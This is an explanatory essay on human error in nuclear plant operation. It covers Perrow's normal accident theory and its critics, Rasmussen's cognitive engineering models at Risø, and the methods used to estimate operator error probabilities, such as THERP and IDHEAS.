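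### Was it bound to happen?

Perrow wrote a paper for the Commission on the organisational side of the accident, but he later rejected the Commission's whole approach. He argued that better training, design and management would help only at the margins. He called some accidents "normal", meaning that they follow from the structure of the system, however rare they are.

Two properties matter in his theory. A system has complex interactions when its parts affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see, for instance through shared equipment, feedback loops and indirect measurements. It is tightly coupled when processes happen fast and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so a failure in one part spreads quickly. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are at least understandable. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can fill in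 for an absent teacher, for example. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

In such a system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody has foreseen, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, any one of which the crew could have handled easily. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. Designers cannot prevent such combinations by adding safety equipment, because the equipment adds more interactions.

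The theory also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. Fast, tightly coupled processes need central control and fixed responses, but unexpected interactions need people close to the equipment who are free to work out what is happening. Perrow doubts that one organisation can provide both, and concludes that society should abandon or radically redesign some potentially catastrophic systems.

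The Kemeny Commission also called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable", but it thought so because of a list of deficiencies, which can be corrected. Perrow thought that a plant without those deficiencies would still have had a serious accident sooner or later.

Andrew Hopkins argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that it was not, and that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. He also suggests that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from the operators, and notes that a management explanation does this just as well.

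The Davis-Besse memos strongly support Hopkins. Perrow answers that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and no operator could have remembered them all. That is a fair point about a crew on shift, but Dunn's memo was not lost among those reports. Dunn sent it to a named manager, described the danger to the core, called the matter very serious and set out the rule to adopt. Somebody could have acted on it without hindsight.

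Perrow's better point is that correcting one mistake can make another more likely. He reports that the instructions issued after the accident, which favoured keeping injection on, proved dangerous at another plant within months. But the plant then revised them, as one would expect if people can learn to manage such systems.

Other critics question how much the theory covers. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that it applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. Perrow partly concedes the first point. He attributes most accidents to preventable failures of single components, and he does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents. That leaves Three Mile Island as the main example, so the theory is much weaker if Hopkins is right about that accident.

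Researchers in a rival school, high reliability theory, argue that organisations can run dangerous systems safely through training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's fitted better. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes the view of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies the same kinds of interaction as Perrow but is more confident that better engineering and organisation can control them.

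In 1981 Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of American nuclear power, and he predicted about 16 more within five years. His prediction can't be scored exactly because "near accident" is too loose a term. But no American power reactor has since suffered core damage on the scale of Three Mile Island, which is evidence against his gloomier expectations, though not against the claim that such accidents are possible. He later allowed that people might find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

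He argued that people faced with an unfamiliar event explain it in terms of familiar ones and discount the readings that do not fit. One supervisor recalled knowing that something was different that morning, yet "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". This account of the operators does not depend on whether accidents are inevitable.

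## How did cognitive engineers describe what an operator thinks?

A group at Risø, Denmark's national laboratory for atomic research, began studying operators' thinking in the 1960s. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) reviews 17 years of this work, nearly all of it done before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By 1974 the group had a model of how a skilled operator comes to misread an unfamiliar fault.

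The group's leader, Jens Rasmussen, an engineer, joined Risø in 1956 and ran its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to a tribute by the US National Academy of Engineering. In *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, Kant (2016) explains how Rasmussen moved from the reliability of reactor instruments to the reliability of people. Adding equipment for very rare faults may cost too much, so a plant needs someone who can improvise, but that person can also do things that nobody planned for. A 1976 Risø report that Kant quotes calls the human element "the imp of the system".

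Computers made the question more practical. In a conventional control room, designers mainly chose and arranged meters and knobs, but a computer screen can show the same measurements in many forms. In *The human data processor as a system component*, Rasmussen (1974) argued that the form should suit the way operators think. The term "cognitive engineering" came later, and *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1982) credits it to the psychologist Donald Norman.

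### Listening to people at work

The Risø group tried out a digital console at a research reactor and, as Vicente recounts, analysed more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries. They also carried out two field studies in which people talked through their work as they did it. One study was of people repairing electronic equipment, and the other was of people running a conventional power plant.

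The recordings from power-plant start-ups contained surprisingly little reasoning. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, found that operators seldom read out a number or described a plan. Mostly they said what they knew, for instance that a boiler was ready to start. They seemed to know where to look next. They reasoned aloud in detail only when a problem was unfamiliar, and such problems were too rare in a working plant to provide many recordings.

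Rasmussen therefore used the electronics technicians to study how people look for faults, and analysed 40 of their transcripts. In the workshop, they usually made a rapid series of checks and judged each reading separately. They kept to familiar search routines even when the readings they already had allowed a short cut. When measurements were unpleasant or risky to take, they reasoned more carefully from how the equipment worked.

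Two other researchers, Moray and Drury, questioned the method in the published discussion of the paper. Moray asked which part of a person's thinking such transcripts could capture, and Rasmussen said he did not yet know. Drury asked whether anyone had shown that talking aloud did not disturb the work. Rasmussen knew of no such evidence, but said that even discussing possible improvements with the technicians after about 30 recordings had not noticeably changed how they worked. He added that skilled people stopped talking if it got in the way. That makes disturbance less of a concern, but it also suggests that the recordings contain the least information about the moments when the work was hardest.

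The error reports helped with this problem because mistakes can reveal more about how people think than successes do. Rasmussen and Lind point out that when people are well adapted to a task, their behaviour mainly reflects the task. Their mental habits become visible when the adaptation fails.

### A slow processor and a fast one

The 1974 model represents an operator as two linked information processors. The conscious processor is slow, handles one thing at a time and has a small working memory. People need it for unusual situations that call for reasoning. The subconscious processor handles many things at once. It recognises patterns, guides movements and maintains a running internal model of what the surroundings will do next. Events that depart from this internal model interrupt conscious thought.

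Rasmussen began his report with a passage from Xavier de Maistre, a French writer of the 1790s who divided himself into a soul and a beast. The beast could make breakfast while the soul daydreamed, until a burning log rolled near the fire tongs and the beast picked up the tongs. Rasmussen's own example was learning to drive. A beginner thinks about every gear change, while an experienced driver plans a meeting while driving to it. Conscious effort can even interfere with a familiar task. Danish cyclists who tried to remember the code of a lock they had opened for years sometimes could not open it until they thought about something else.

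Rasmussen observed that control room operators often responded to a warning during start-up without consulting the instruments, because they had followed the process closely enough to know what the warning meant. At another stage, they might respond differently, and correctly, to the same warning without realising that their response had changed. Rasmussen called this "process feel". It easily stops matching the actual state of an automated plant, and the operator then usually learns of a fault from an alarm.

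Suppose the water level in a steam generator keeps falling although the panel shows the feedwater valve open. The valve's stem has broken, and the disc has dropped and blocks most of the pipe. The panel still shows the valve open because the indicator follows the stem, which is still raised. An operator who has been adjusting the feedwater by hand may sense that the level isn't responding as usual. On a quiet night with the feedwater on automatic, the same operator may notice nothing until the alarm sounds, and then has to work out the situation from the beginning.

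The model led Rasmussen to question the common advice to show operators less information. He thought that the bottleneck was conscious processing, so a large set of readings in a meaningful pattern might be easier to use than a few separate numbers. Drivers, for example, would hardly do better with a few key measurements in place of their view of the road. This was a hypothesis to test in experiments, and he called the whole model a very crude sketch. He borrowed from computer engineering to build it and did not claim that it described the brain's actual parts.

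### The decision ladder

Rasmussen also mapped the steps between noticing that something needs attention and acting on it. He took the kinds of knowledge that operators had announced in the recordings and put them in the order a novice would have to follow. In his drawing, the steps form a ladder. One leg goes up from the readings to their meaning, and the other goes down from a goal to the controls. Most steps answer a question:

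| Step | Question | With the falling water level |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | | The low-level alarm sounds |
| Observation | What's going on? | The level is falling, the valve reads open, and less feedwater is arriving than steam is leaving |
| Identification | What lies behind it? | The generator is losing more water than it receives |
| Interpretation | What's the effect? | It will eventually run dry and stop removing heat |
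| Evaluation | Which goal to choose? | Removing heat matters more than making electricity |
| Task | Which change is appropriate? | Reduce the reactor's power and supply water by another route |
| Procedure | How to do it? | Choose the pumps and valves, and the order in which to use them |
| Execution | | Operate the controls |

The operator in this example has not found the broken valve. Rasmussen argued that in an emergency people should first identify which balance has been upset, such as water in against steam out, and look for the faulty part once the plant is stable. An operator can often restore the balance without knowing the cause, but still has to identify the upset correctly. If the level gauge were at fault, extra water could overfill the generator, so the comparison of feedwater and steam flow matters.

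Experts rarely go through every step of the ladder. They may recognize the plant's state, or even what to do, directly from a familiar pattern of readings. One piece of knowledge can also bring up another by association, as when identifying the state brings the usual action to mind. Operators may start partway up the ladder or go back for another reading. These shortcuts make operators faster and usually work well.

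They can also mislead. An operator who dealt with a faulty level gauge last week may see a low level and an open valve, conclude that the gauge has failed again, and call a technician. In the 1974 report, Rasmussen describes several ways in which operators go wrong:

- They skip a step they need, because the readings resemble a familiar situation.
- They stop to think, but only to test their first guess, and they check the wrong readings.
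- They look at the right readings but cannot keep them all in mind.
- Their understanding of the plant is incomplete or has faded.

He added that operators who make such a mistake usually carry out some other task rather than do nothing, which gives the plant a second problem. The crew at Three Mile Island did this when they cut emergency injection during a leak.

Rasmussen had little faith in telling operators to be more careful. He also doubted that more lessons in theory would help experienced people, because they were likely to skip the step where they would use it. He wanted displays that made operators uncertain when a situation only looked familiar, so that they would stop and think.

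He was wary of computers that suggested diagnoses. A cautious program would list many trivial or very unlikely possibilities, and an operator under pressure could not be expected to work through them. He thought a computer meant to diagnose faults should act automatically or give clear orders, and its designers should take full responsibility. Otherwise, it should help operators check the explanation they already thought most likely. However, a crew with a wrong explanation may check it against the wrong evidence.

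### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen's best-known scheme sorts behaviour by what controls it. He set it out fully in 1983. According to Rasmussen, in *Skills, Rules and Knowledge*, people work at three levels:

- **Skill:** practised movements run smoothly without much attention. People usually cannot explain how they do it.
- **Rule:** people recognise a situation and apply a stored rule, which they may have learned from experience, from a colleague or from a written procedure. They can usually state the rule.
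- **Knowledge:** no rule fits, so people set a goal, reason from their understanding of the system and test possible plans, either in their heads or by trying them.

The last name can be confusing, because experienced operators know a great deal yet spend most of their time at the other two levels. Here "knowledge" means reasoning from how the system works, which is slow even for experts. The 1974 report also points out that in a well-designed plant the most dangerous situations are the rarest, so operators have had the least practice with the situations that require their hardest thinking.

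An operator can use the same reading differently at each level. Rasmussen illustrates this with a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. An operator who is steering the flow towards a target uses the reading as a *signal* and keeps adjusting the valve as the needle moves. An operator who checks the meter with the valve shut uses the reading as a *sign* that calls for a known response. If the meter reads zero, it is fine, and if it reads slightly above zero, it needs recalibrating. If it still reads above zero after recalibration, the rule no longer helps. The operator then has to work out what could be causing the reading, perhaps a leak, and is using it as a *symbol*.

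The same three levels apply to the falling water level. At the skill level, an operator adjusts the feedwater by hand to bring the needle back to its mark. At the rule level, the operator takes a low reading as a sign to open the valve or, if the valve is already open, perhaps to check the gauge. At the knowledge level, the operator takes the reading as an amount of water, which can keep falling only if more water leaves than arrives. If the valve were really open and the pumps were working, enough water should be arriving. An operator who reasons this way has grounds to doubt the valve indicator, even without having seen a broken stem before.

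Rasmussen found an example in the Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. Edward Frederick said he had interpreted the pressurizer gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that designers had expected. Craig Faust said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to use, although nobody had written one for their situation. In Rasmussen's terms, they treated the readings as signs when they needed symbols, and they found it hard to stop looking for a rule that did not exist. The testimony fits his scheme well, but the operators gave it after they had learned what had gone wrong.

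James Reason based a model of human error on the three levels, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts, and some methods for estimating error probabilities also use them.

### From purpose to pipework

To reason about a plant, an operator needs some picture of how it works. A complete picture would be far too large to keep in mind. In recordings from computer maintenance and process control, Rasmussen noticed that people coped by moving between descriptions of the same system, some concrete and some quite general. He arranged these descriptions in an abstraction hierarchy with five levels:

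| Level | In the feedwater system |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Make electricity safely |
| Abstract function | Balance water in against steam out, and heat in against heat out |
| Generalised function | Supply feedwater, transfer heat, control the water level |
| Physical function | The pump raises the water's pressure, and the valve lets it through or holds it back |
| Physical form | The size, shape and position of the pump, pipe, stem and disc |

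Readers can move down the table to see how a function is achieved and up to see why it is needed. For example, the plant keeps its water in balance by supplying feedwater, and it needs a valve in the feedwater line to control that supply. The links branch in both directions because one piece of equipment can serve several purposes and one purpose can have several means. This can help when the main feedwater line can't supply enough water, because the operator can move up to the general function and then down another route to the emergency feedwater pumps.

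Rasmussen also distinguished the reasons for a part, which come from higher levels of the hierarchy, from the causes of a failure, which come from lower levels. A valve is there because the plant needs to control its feedwater. If the valve's stem breaks, the disc drops and less water arrives, so the balance fails and the generator begins to lose its ability to remove heat. An operator can use the higher levels to work out what should be happening and the lower levels to find out why it isn't.

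Different jobs require different levels of description. Rasmussen and Lind suggest that operators compensating for a disturbance should describe it as a problem with the flow of mass or energy. People repairing the fault have to find the physical part. The operator with the falling water level starts near the top of the table, and the maintenance crew later works near the bottom. Rasmussen and Lind also drew a pressurised-water reactor as a network of stores, flows and barriers for water and energy, so that designers could describe control tasks in the same way at every level before deciding which to give to people and which to machines.

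The scheme helps with unexpected events because it does not start from a list of faults. An operator needs to recognise only that the plant has departed from its intended state, even if nobody predicted how it would. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen later based a method for designing displays on these ideas.

The Risø group went on to study other workplaces. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) drew on process plants, electronics workshops, libraries, hospitals and factories. Kim Vicente's textbook *Cognitive Work Analysis* describes the resulting method as a way to design computer systems that help workers adapt to the unexpected. The method maps the constraints on a job, meaning what the work requires and allows. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) distinguishes it from cognitive task analysis, a looser family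 of methods for finding out how people do the mental part of their jobs. For the steam generator, a task analyst might ask experienced operators how they recognise a blocked feedwater line. A work analyst would map every way of getting water into the generator, including ways no operator has used.

### People and machines as one system

Most of these tools describe the thinking of one person, but a control room has a crew, written procedures and a lot of automatic equipment. Rasmussen's colleagues Hollnagel and Lind argued in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* (1982) that neither control theory nor human factors had workable answers for the complexity of the new systems.

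A year later, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed a different starting point in *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted in 1999). They contrasted their approach with older studies of people and machines, which had dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side of the work. They treated people and machines as one joint cognitive system. Sanderson quotes their later definition of such a system as a person or an intelligent device combined with others, or with the objects and rules they use in their work. In the example, the system could include the operator, a colleague, the level gauge, the valve indicator, the alarm, the procedure and the automatic feedwater controller.

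When the level started to fall, the controller opened the valve further, as designed. This had no effect because the stem was broken, and the operator could see only that the valve read open. Someone who studied only the operator's thinking might conclude that the operator should have doubted the indicator. Someone who studied the joint system would also ask why the controller kept opening the valve when the flow did not increase, and why nothing on the panel showed this. They might recommend an alarm that compares the flow with the valve's position, or a rule that a field operator must go and look at the valve.

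The proposal also changes how researchers collect evidence. Sanderson explains that Woods and colleagues study people, their tools and the demands of the work together, because separate studies of each would miss how they affect one another. The participants should be qualified, the problems realistic and the tools similar to the real ones, so a test in which students read numbers from a new display would not be enough.

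The wider view makes it harder to decide where the analysis should stop. The maintenance department, the valve's manufacturer and the NRC all affect what happens in the control room, and an analyst could reasonably include any of them. Calling a machine "cognitive" can also be confusing. For Hollnagel and Woods, the feedwater controller qualifies if it helps keep the plant under control, but readers could easily take the word to mean that it thinks like a person.

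Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticize the older field for treating people as components, and argue that its usual remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) can make the original problems worse. This criticism does not fit Rasmussen well. He put "system component" in the title of his 1974 report, but he also wrote there that a person is far more than a mechanical data processor. Kant thinks Rasmussen wanted operators to be responsible decision makers and not cogs.

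### Do the models predict anything?

An observer cannot easily tell which level a person is working at. Two operators may take the same action and both say that the feedwater valve has failed, one because it failed last month and the other because the flows don't balance. Rasmussen wrote that the boundary between skill and rule is not distinct and depends on training and attention. He also thought that whether a reading acts as a signal, a sign or a symbol depends mostly on what the operator intends and expects, which a camera cannot record.

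A researcher could partly avoid this by changing the fault. If the pipe were leaking and the valve were sound, the operator who relied on last month's rule would probably still blame the valve, while the one who reasoned from the flows would be more likely to find the leak. Designers can also use the levels without classifying every action, because they mainly need to know whether a task will require reasoning at some point and whether the display will support it.

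The lack of firm predictions is a more serious problem. Almost any behaviour fits on the decision ladder, because operators can start anywhere, skip steps and go back. Rasmussen and Lind concede that the ladder is a framework for mapping possible decisions, not a model of performance. They considered it unrealistic to model a person's detailed reasoning in an unfamiliar situation. Rasmussen argued that designers can still do a lot with a model that predicts only the kind of behaviour a display will produce, such as whether operators will follow a habit or stop to think. He also wrote that a model can be validated only by testing its limits and errors, not by showing that it matches people's successes.

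The early work does fairly well on that test. The 1974 report warned that operators would slip into a familiar routine when an unusual fault resembled a common one, and the crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island later did much the same. But the warning was general, and many confused crews would fit it. Carlyle Michelson's warning about small leaks, made before the Three Mile Island accident, was a stronger prediction because it named both the fault and the wrong response. Rasmussen had suggested a more systematic way to find such cases, by comparing the features of each emergency with those of everyday tasks, since studying the emergency alone would not show which habit operators were likely to fall back on.

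The amount of work is a further obstacle. *Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) describes how to turn records of operators at work into general findings. The records may come from routine event reports, interviews after an incident, or training and research simulators. The analyst puts the fragments on a timeline, translates them into theoretical terms, compares many cases to find typical patterns, and finally describes the operators' abilities without reference to any particular event. Making the timeline is fairly simple, but the later stages need special methods and a very experienced analyst.

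Not every study has to go that far. Hollnagel and colleagues note that an instructor can use the timeline and the translated description to give a crew feedback, and that comparing many cases helps to evaluate a whole training programme. The most general findings may also apply outside the industry that produced them. Sanderson cites Yan Xiao's study of anaesthetists, who filled and arranged their syringes before an operation. Xiao concluded that experienced people in complex jobs make later decisions easier by preparing for them. That could well be true of reactor crews too, but it would need to be tested.

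Sanderson, who helped develop a program for this kind of analysis in the 1990s, wrote in 2017 that analysts still lacked robust tools for moving between raw records and interpretations of them. Analysts have to make many of the judgements themselves, and two of them may reasonably interpret the same recording differently.

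## How is the chance of an operator error estimated?

Studies of plant risk have to include the probability of human error because an accident can depend as much on a valve left shut by mistake as on a broken pump. Methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a given task are called human reliability analysis. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) included such estimates in its calculation of accident risk. Two people who worked on the study then wrote the handbook whose formulas analysts still use.

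### People in the fault trees

For a large pipe break, the WASH-1400 analysts asked in turn whether the plant would have electric power, whether emergency cooling would work, whether other systems would remove radioactive material, and whether the containment would hold. These questions form an "event tree", in which each question has a success branch and a failure branch. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the chance of that sequence. To find the chance that emergency cooling fails, analysts draw a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to its possible causes. These include equipment faults and human mistakes, and the calculation needs a probability for each.

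*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes how the study accounted for human error. The analysts gave each error a typical probability and a range, generally from a third to three times that value or from a tenth to ten times. A computer then drew random values from these ranges to show how much the uncertainty affected the result. The analysts also included some actions that no procedure called for, such as operating a neighbouring switch by mistake during a leak.

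Many of the errors happen long before the accident. In one of the handbook's examples, there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone leaves the main valve on an emergency coolant supply in the wrong position after a test, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody corrects it at the time. If the next test is 90 days away, the probability that the supply is unavailable is 0.001. Two monthly checks before then, each with a 5 per cent chance of missing the error, reduce this to about 0.0004. A mistake of the same kind had shut off both emergency feedwater lines at Three Mile Island.

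### From a task to a number

The handbook's method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It grew out of work at Sandia in the 1950s on the reliability of nuclear weapons, and Swain introduced the name in 1962. The analyst chooses a system failure to study, splits the related jobs into steps, estimates the chance of an error at each step and combines the results in an event tree.

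Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, work through a crew's response to a small coolant leak. The analyst visits the plant, goes through the procedure with the operators and lists what could go wrong. Each possible error then gets a base probability from the handbook's tables:

| Possible error | Base probability |
|---|---|
| Missing a step in a long written procedure that has no boxes to tick | 0.01 |
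| Misreading a value on a graph | 0.01 |
| Misreading a chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among similar ones that differ only in their labels | 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong switch in a group arranged by function | 0.001 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 |

These values apply to an experienced operator in normal conditions. For the leak, Bell and Swain assume moderately high stress, which doubles the chance of an error in a simple step and multiplies it by five in tasks such as monitoring a changing reading. The chance of missing the step to cut back the emergency injection therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Another operator has to work outside the control room in hot, uncomfortable protective clothing, so they double the error probabilities there again, to 0.04.

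A colleague may notice the mistake. Bell and Swain suppose that the most junior of three operators goes out to the valves, a second directs the junior operator by telephone, and the third works the panels. They judge that the second operator would catch about half of the third's errors, which brings the chance of an uncorrected omission back to about 0.01.

### When two people make the same mistake

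A trained colleague may catch only half of the first operator's errors because the two work in the same room, with the same procedure and the same displays. Whatever misled one could well mislead the other. Swain and Guttmann call this dependence and warn that ignoring it can make a plant look far safer than it is.

Suppose that one person does a job, another checks it, and each would fail 1 time in 100 when working alone. If their errors are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 times. If the checker always repeats the first person's mistake, both fail 100 times in 10,000. Swain and Guttmann placed three levels between these extremes. In the formulas, N is the second person's basic error probability:

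| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | If N = 0.01 | Both fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Each intermediate formula adds to N a fixed share of the gap between N and 1. The share is a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. When N is small, the added share makes up most of the result, so a more careful checker barely helps unless the checking becomes more independent. With moderate dependence, for example, cutting N from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the checker's chance of failure only from 0.151 to 0.144.

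The same formulas cover successive steps by one person. Analysts choose the level of dependence from how close the actions are in time, place and purpose, and how similar the people are in training and status. Swain and Guttmann give the example of checking a tax return. Someone who adds up a column again straight away, in the same direction, is quite likely to repeat a slip. Adding in the other direction makes this less likely, and waiting a day makes the second sum nearly independent of the first. But a person who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction will probably misunderstand it again the next day.

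In some cases the analyst can work out directly how much one error depends on another. Suppose a technician checks the settings of three safety instruments with test equipment that may be set up wrongly. WASH-1400 put the chance of a wrong set-up at 1 in 100. If the set-up is wrong, all three instruments appear to need adjusting. The report assumed that the technician would adjust the first without suspecting anything, but would become suspicious at the second 9 times in 10. That gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of missetting all three. Treating them as three unrelated errors, each with a 1 in 100 chance, would give 1 in a million.

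According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, the shares of a twentieth, a seventh and a half had no documented technical basis, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The 1980 draft does give some reasoning. Swain and Guttmann had tried an evenly spaced scale, but in the example above even low dependence would have raised the joint failures from 1 to 25 in 10,000, which they thought was too big a jump. They also tried a logarithmic scale, but considered the joint probabilities it gave unrealistically low. They settled on values that gave believable results, rather than deriving them from measurements.

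Yang and Park have begun to measure dependence, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated share ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, mostly well above the handbook's moderate level. The evidence is weak because each estimate depends on one or two double failures in at most 16 runs. Yang and Park also assumed that the second action would fail only 1 time in 1,000 by itself, although the students failed the first actions between 6 and 33 per cent of the time. If they were about as likely to fail the second action, some of the apparent dependence was due to inexperience.

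### Where the base values come from

Swain and Guttmann based the tables on laboratory studies and data from other industries where they could, and otherwise on incident reports, interviews and their own experience as psychologists. They acknowledged that much of the handbook was their judgement, writing "we hope that others will verify our speculations". The ranges around the values were also judgements, and Bell and Swain point out that they are not statistical confidence limits.

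Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues reported in *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984) that most data on nuclear operators still came from expert opinion or from other jobs, such as aviation and military work. Their project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory timed licensed operators during simulated emergencies and compared the results with events at working plants. This produced response times and some records of missed steps, but they said it did not establish what the operators should have done or how the rest of the plant should have behaved meanwhile.

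Event reports are another source, although they are better at showing how people fail than how often. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 reported events at Chinese plants and found faults in the displays or controls in more than 40 per cent of them. To turn such a count into an error probability, an analyst would also need to know how many times people used the same displays without trouble, which event reports don't record.

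### Errors that begin with a wrong explanation

THERP works best for slips in familiar tasks. Missing a line in a checklist is much the same mistake in a power station as in a weapons factory, so data from one can inform the other. A misdiagnosis, by contrast, depends on the particular fault, the readings it produces and what the crew already believes. Bell and Swain note that most of the values in THERP's tables concern people following rules. They had relatively little information on errors of interpretation.

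Swain and Guttmann's example estimates the chance that an operator forgets to cut back the injection, but at Three Mile Island the damage came from an operator cutting it back when the plant needed it. An analyst who starts from the correct procedure may never put that action on the tree. Swain and Guttmann accepted that analysts could not foresee every unrequested action. A second operator is also a weaker safeguard against this kind of error, because two people who accept the same explanation will agree on the same wrong action.

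The final version of the handbook, published in 1983, added a model of diagnosis. It treats the crew as a unit, and the estimated probability that the crew will fail to diagnose the problem falls as time passes after a clear signal that something is wrong. More time helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. The Three Mile Island crew spent more than two hours fitting new readings into an old explanation.

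Analysts using later methods look for the conditions that make a wrong action seem right. The NRC (2000) designed ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, to search for "error-forcing contexts", combinations of plant conditions and other influences that make an error likely. At Three Mile Island, the context would include the misleading valve light and the training against overfilling. The search covers harmful actions as well as omissions. In an early trial of the underlying ideas, the NRC used real events to identify potentially important human failures that risk studies did not usually include.

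Erik Hollnagel published CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, in 1998. It starts from how much control people have over their work. A crew with time and a plan behaves differently from one reacting to the latest alarm, and CREAM links such modes of control to the errors likely in each. Xiao and colleagues consider both methods an advance on THERP but note that they still rely heavily on expert judgement.

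The NRC's current family of methods is IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes its general form. The analyst breaks a task down into mental activities such as noticing, understanding and deciding, and identifies what could make each one fail. To assess dependence, the analyst considers how the first failure changes the situation for the next action, for instance by leaving operators with less time or a false picture of the plant, rather than simply picking one of five levels as in THERP.

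A more ambitious idea was to simulate the operator's reasoning. *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance* (Woods, Pople and Roth, 1990) described a program for the NRC that took readings from a simulated plant, detected unexpected behaviour, generated explanations and selected actions. A person then carried out those actions on the simulator. An analyst could change the program's knowledge or the readings it received, and see whether it still found the fault.

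The team ran the program on a burst steam generator tube, first in a textbook version and then with a power failure and a second leak. They ran the harder case twice, with more refined knowledge of the plant in one run than in the other. The program's behaviour changed in plausible ways, but plausible behaviour on one family of faults does not establish a probability of error. Specialists at a workshop on the program thought it could supply useful input to risk studies once it could handle more kinds of event.

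A wrong explanation can also cause several later actions to fail. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method for such cases, in which analysts group actions that could all fail for one reason and give each group a single probability. Under older practice, they might have to examine tens of thousands of combinations of errors.

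If other causes seem negligible, the analyst adds the possibility that the crew is pursuing the wrong goal. The suggested probability is 5 in 10,000 when the crew has less than an hour to recover. It falls to 5 in 100,000 when there is more time, because extra staff may arrive and see the mistake. A newcomer helped in this way at Three Mile Island, though such help doesn't always come in time. Both values come from earlier guidance and rules of thumb. Reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaw in the method but wanted more documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

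### Comparing the predictions with real crews

The International HRA Empirical Study, which began in the 2000s, tested whether any of the many methods in use predicted what crews would do. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with burst steam generator tubes and a total loss of feedwater in a simulator at Halden, a research centre in Norway. Each emergency had a standard version and a harder one. About a dozen teams of analysts, most using different methods, received descriptions of the scenarios but not the results. They estimated how likely crews were to fail at particular actions and explained what would make those actions difficult.

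In the standard tube rupture, 1 of the 14 crews took too long to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. In the harder version, which removed the radiation readings that usually reveal a burst tube, 7 did. The analysts' estimates of the chance of error for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. The estimates tended to be higher for harder actions, though there were plenty of exceptions. For the hardest actions, they were often too low. Teams of analysts did better when they had worked out in detail how the scenario would unfold for the crew, whichever formula they then used.

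That study could not fully separate a method's faults from those of the people using it. A later study, with crews at a US plant's training simulator, therefore gave each method to more than one team of analysts. Teams using the same method still reached different estimates, largely because they analysed the tasks in different depth and judged the conditions differently. *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)* (Ekanem, 2013) also lists inconsistency and poor reproducibility among the field's main problems. The NRC stated that one aim of the version of IDHEAS for plants at power was to reduce the differences between analysts.

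The experiments are a better test of the analysts' reasoning than of their probability estimates. If all 14 crews succeed at an action, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, so estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 would both fit the result. Only the difficult actions, where several crews failed, could show that an estimate was clearly too low.

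### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Critics can make a strong case from this record. The base values are largely judgement, analysts disagree by large factors, and multiplying several guesses can produce a very small number that looks like a measurement. Swain and Guttmann wrote that their results could go into a risk study in the same way as those for any other component. Many critics, including Hollnagel and Dekker, reject this view of people. Unlike a valve, an operator responds to what others are doing, so the chance of failure depends on the situation and on everyone else in the room. A manager who sees a low figure may also stop looking for the conditions that would make the error likely.

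The usual reply is that a risk study has to assume some chance of operator error. Leaving an error out amounts to setting its chance to zero, which is a worse estimate than almost anything an analyst would propose. Assuming that people always fail is more cautious, but it ignores the benefits of good training or a clear display, so it cannot help anyone choose between improvements.

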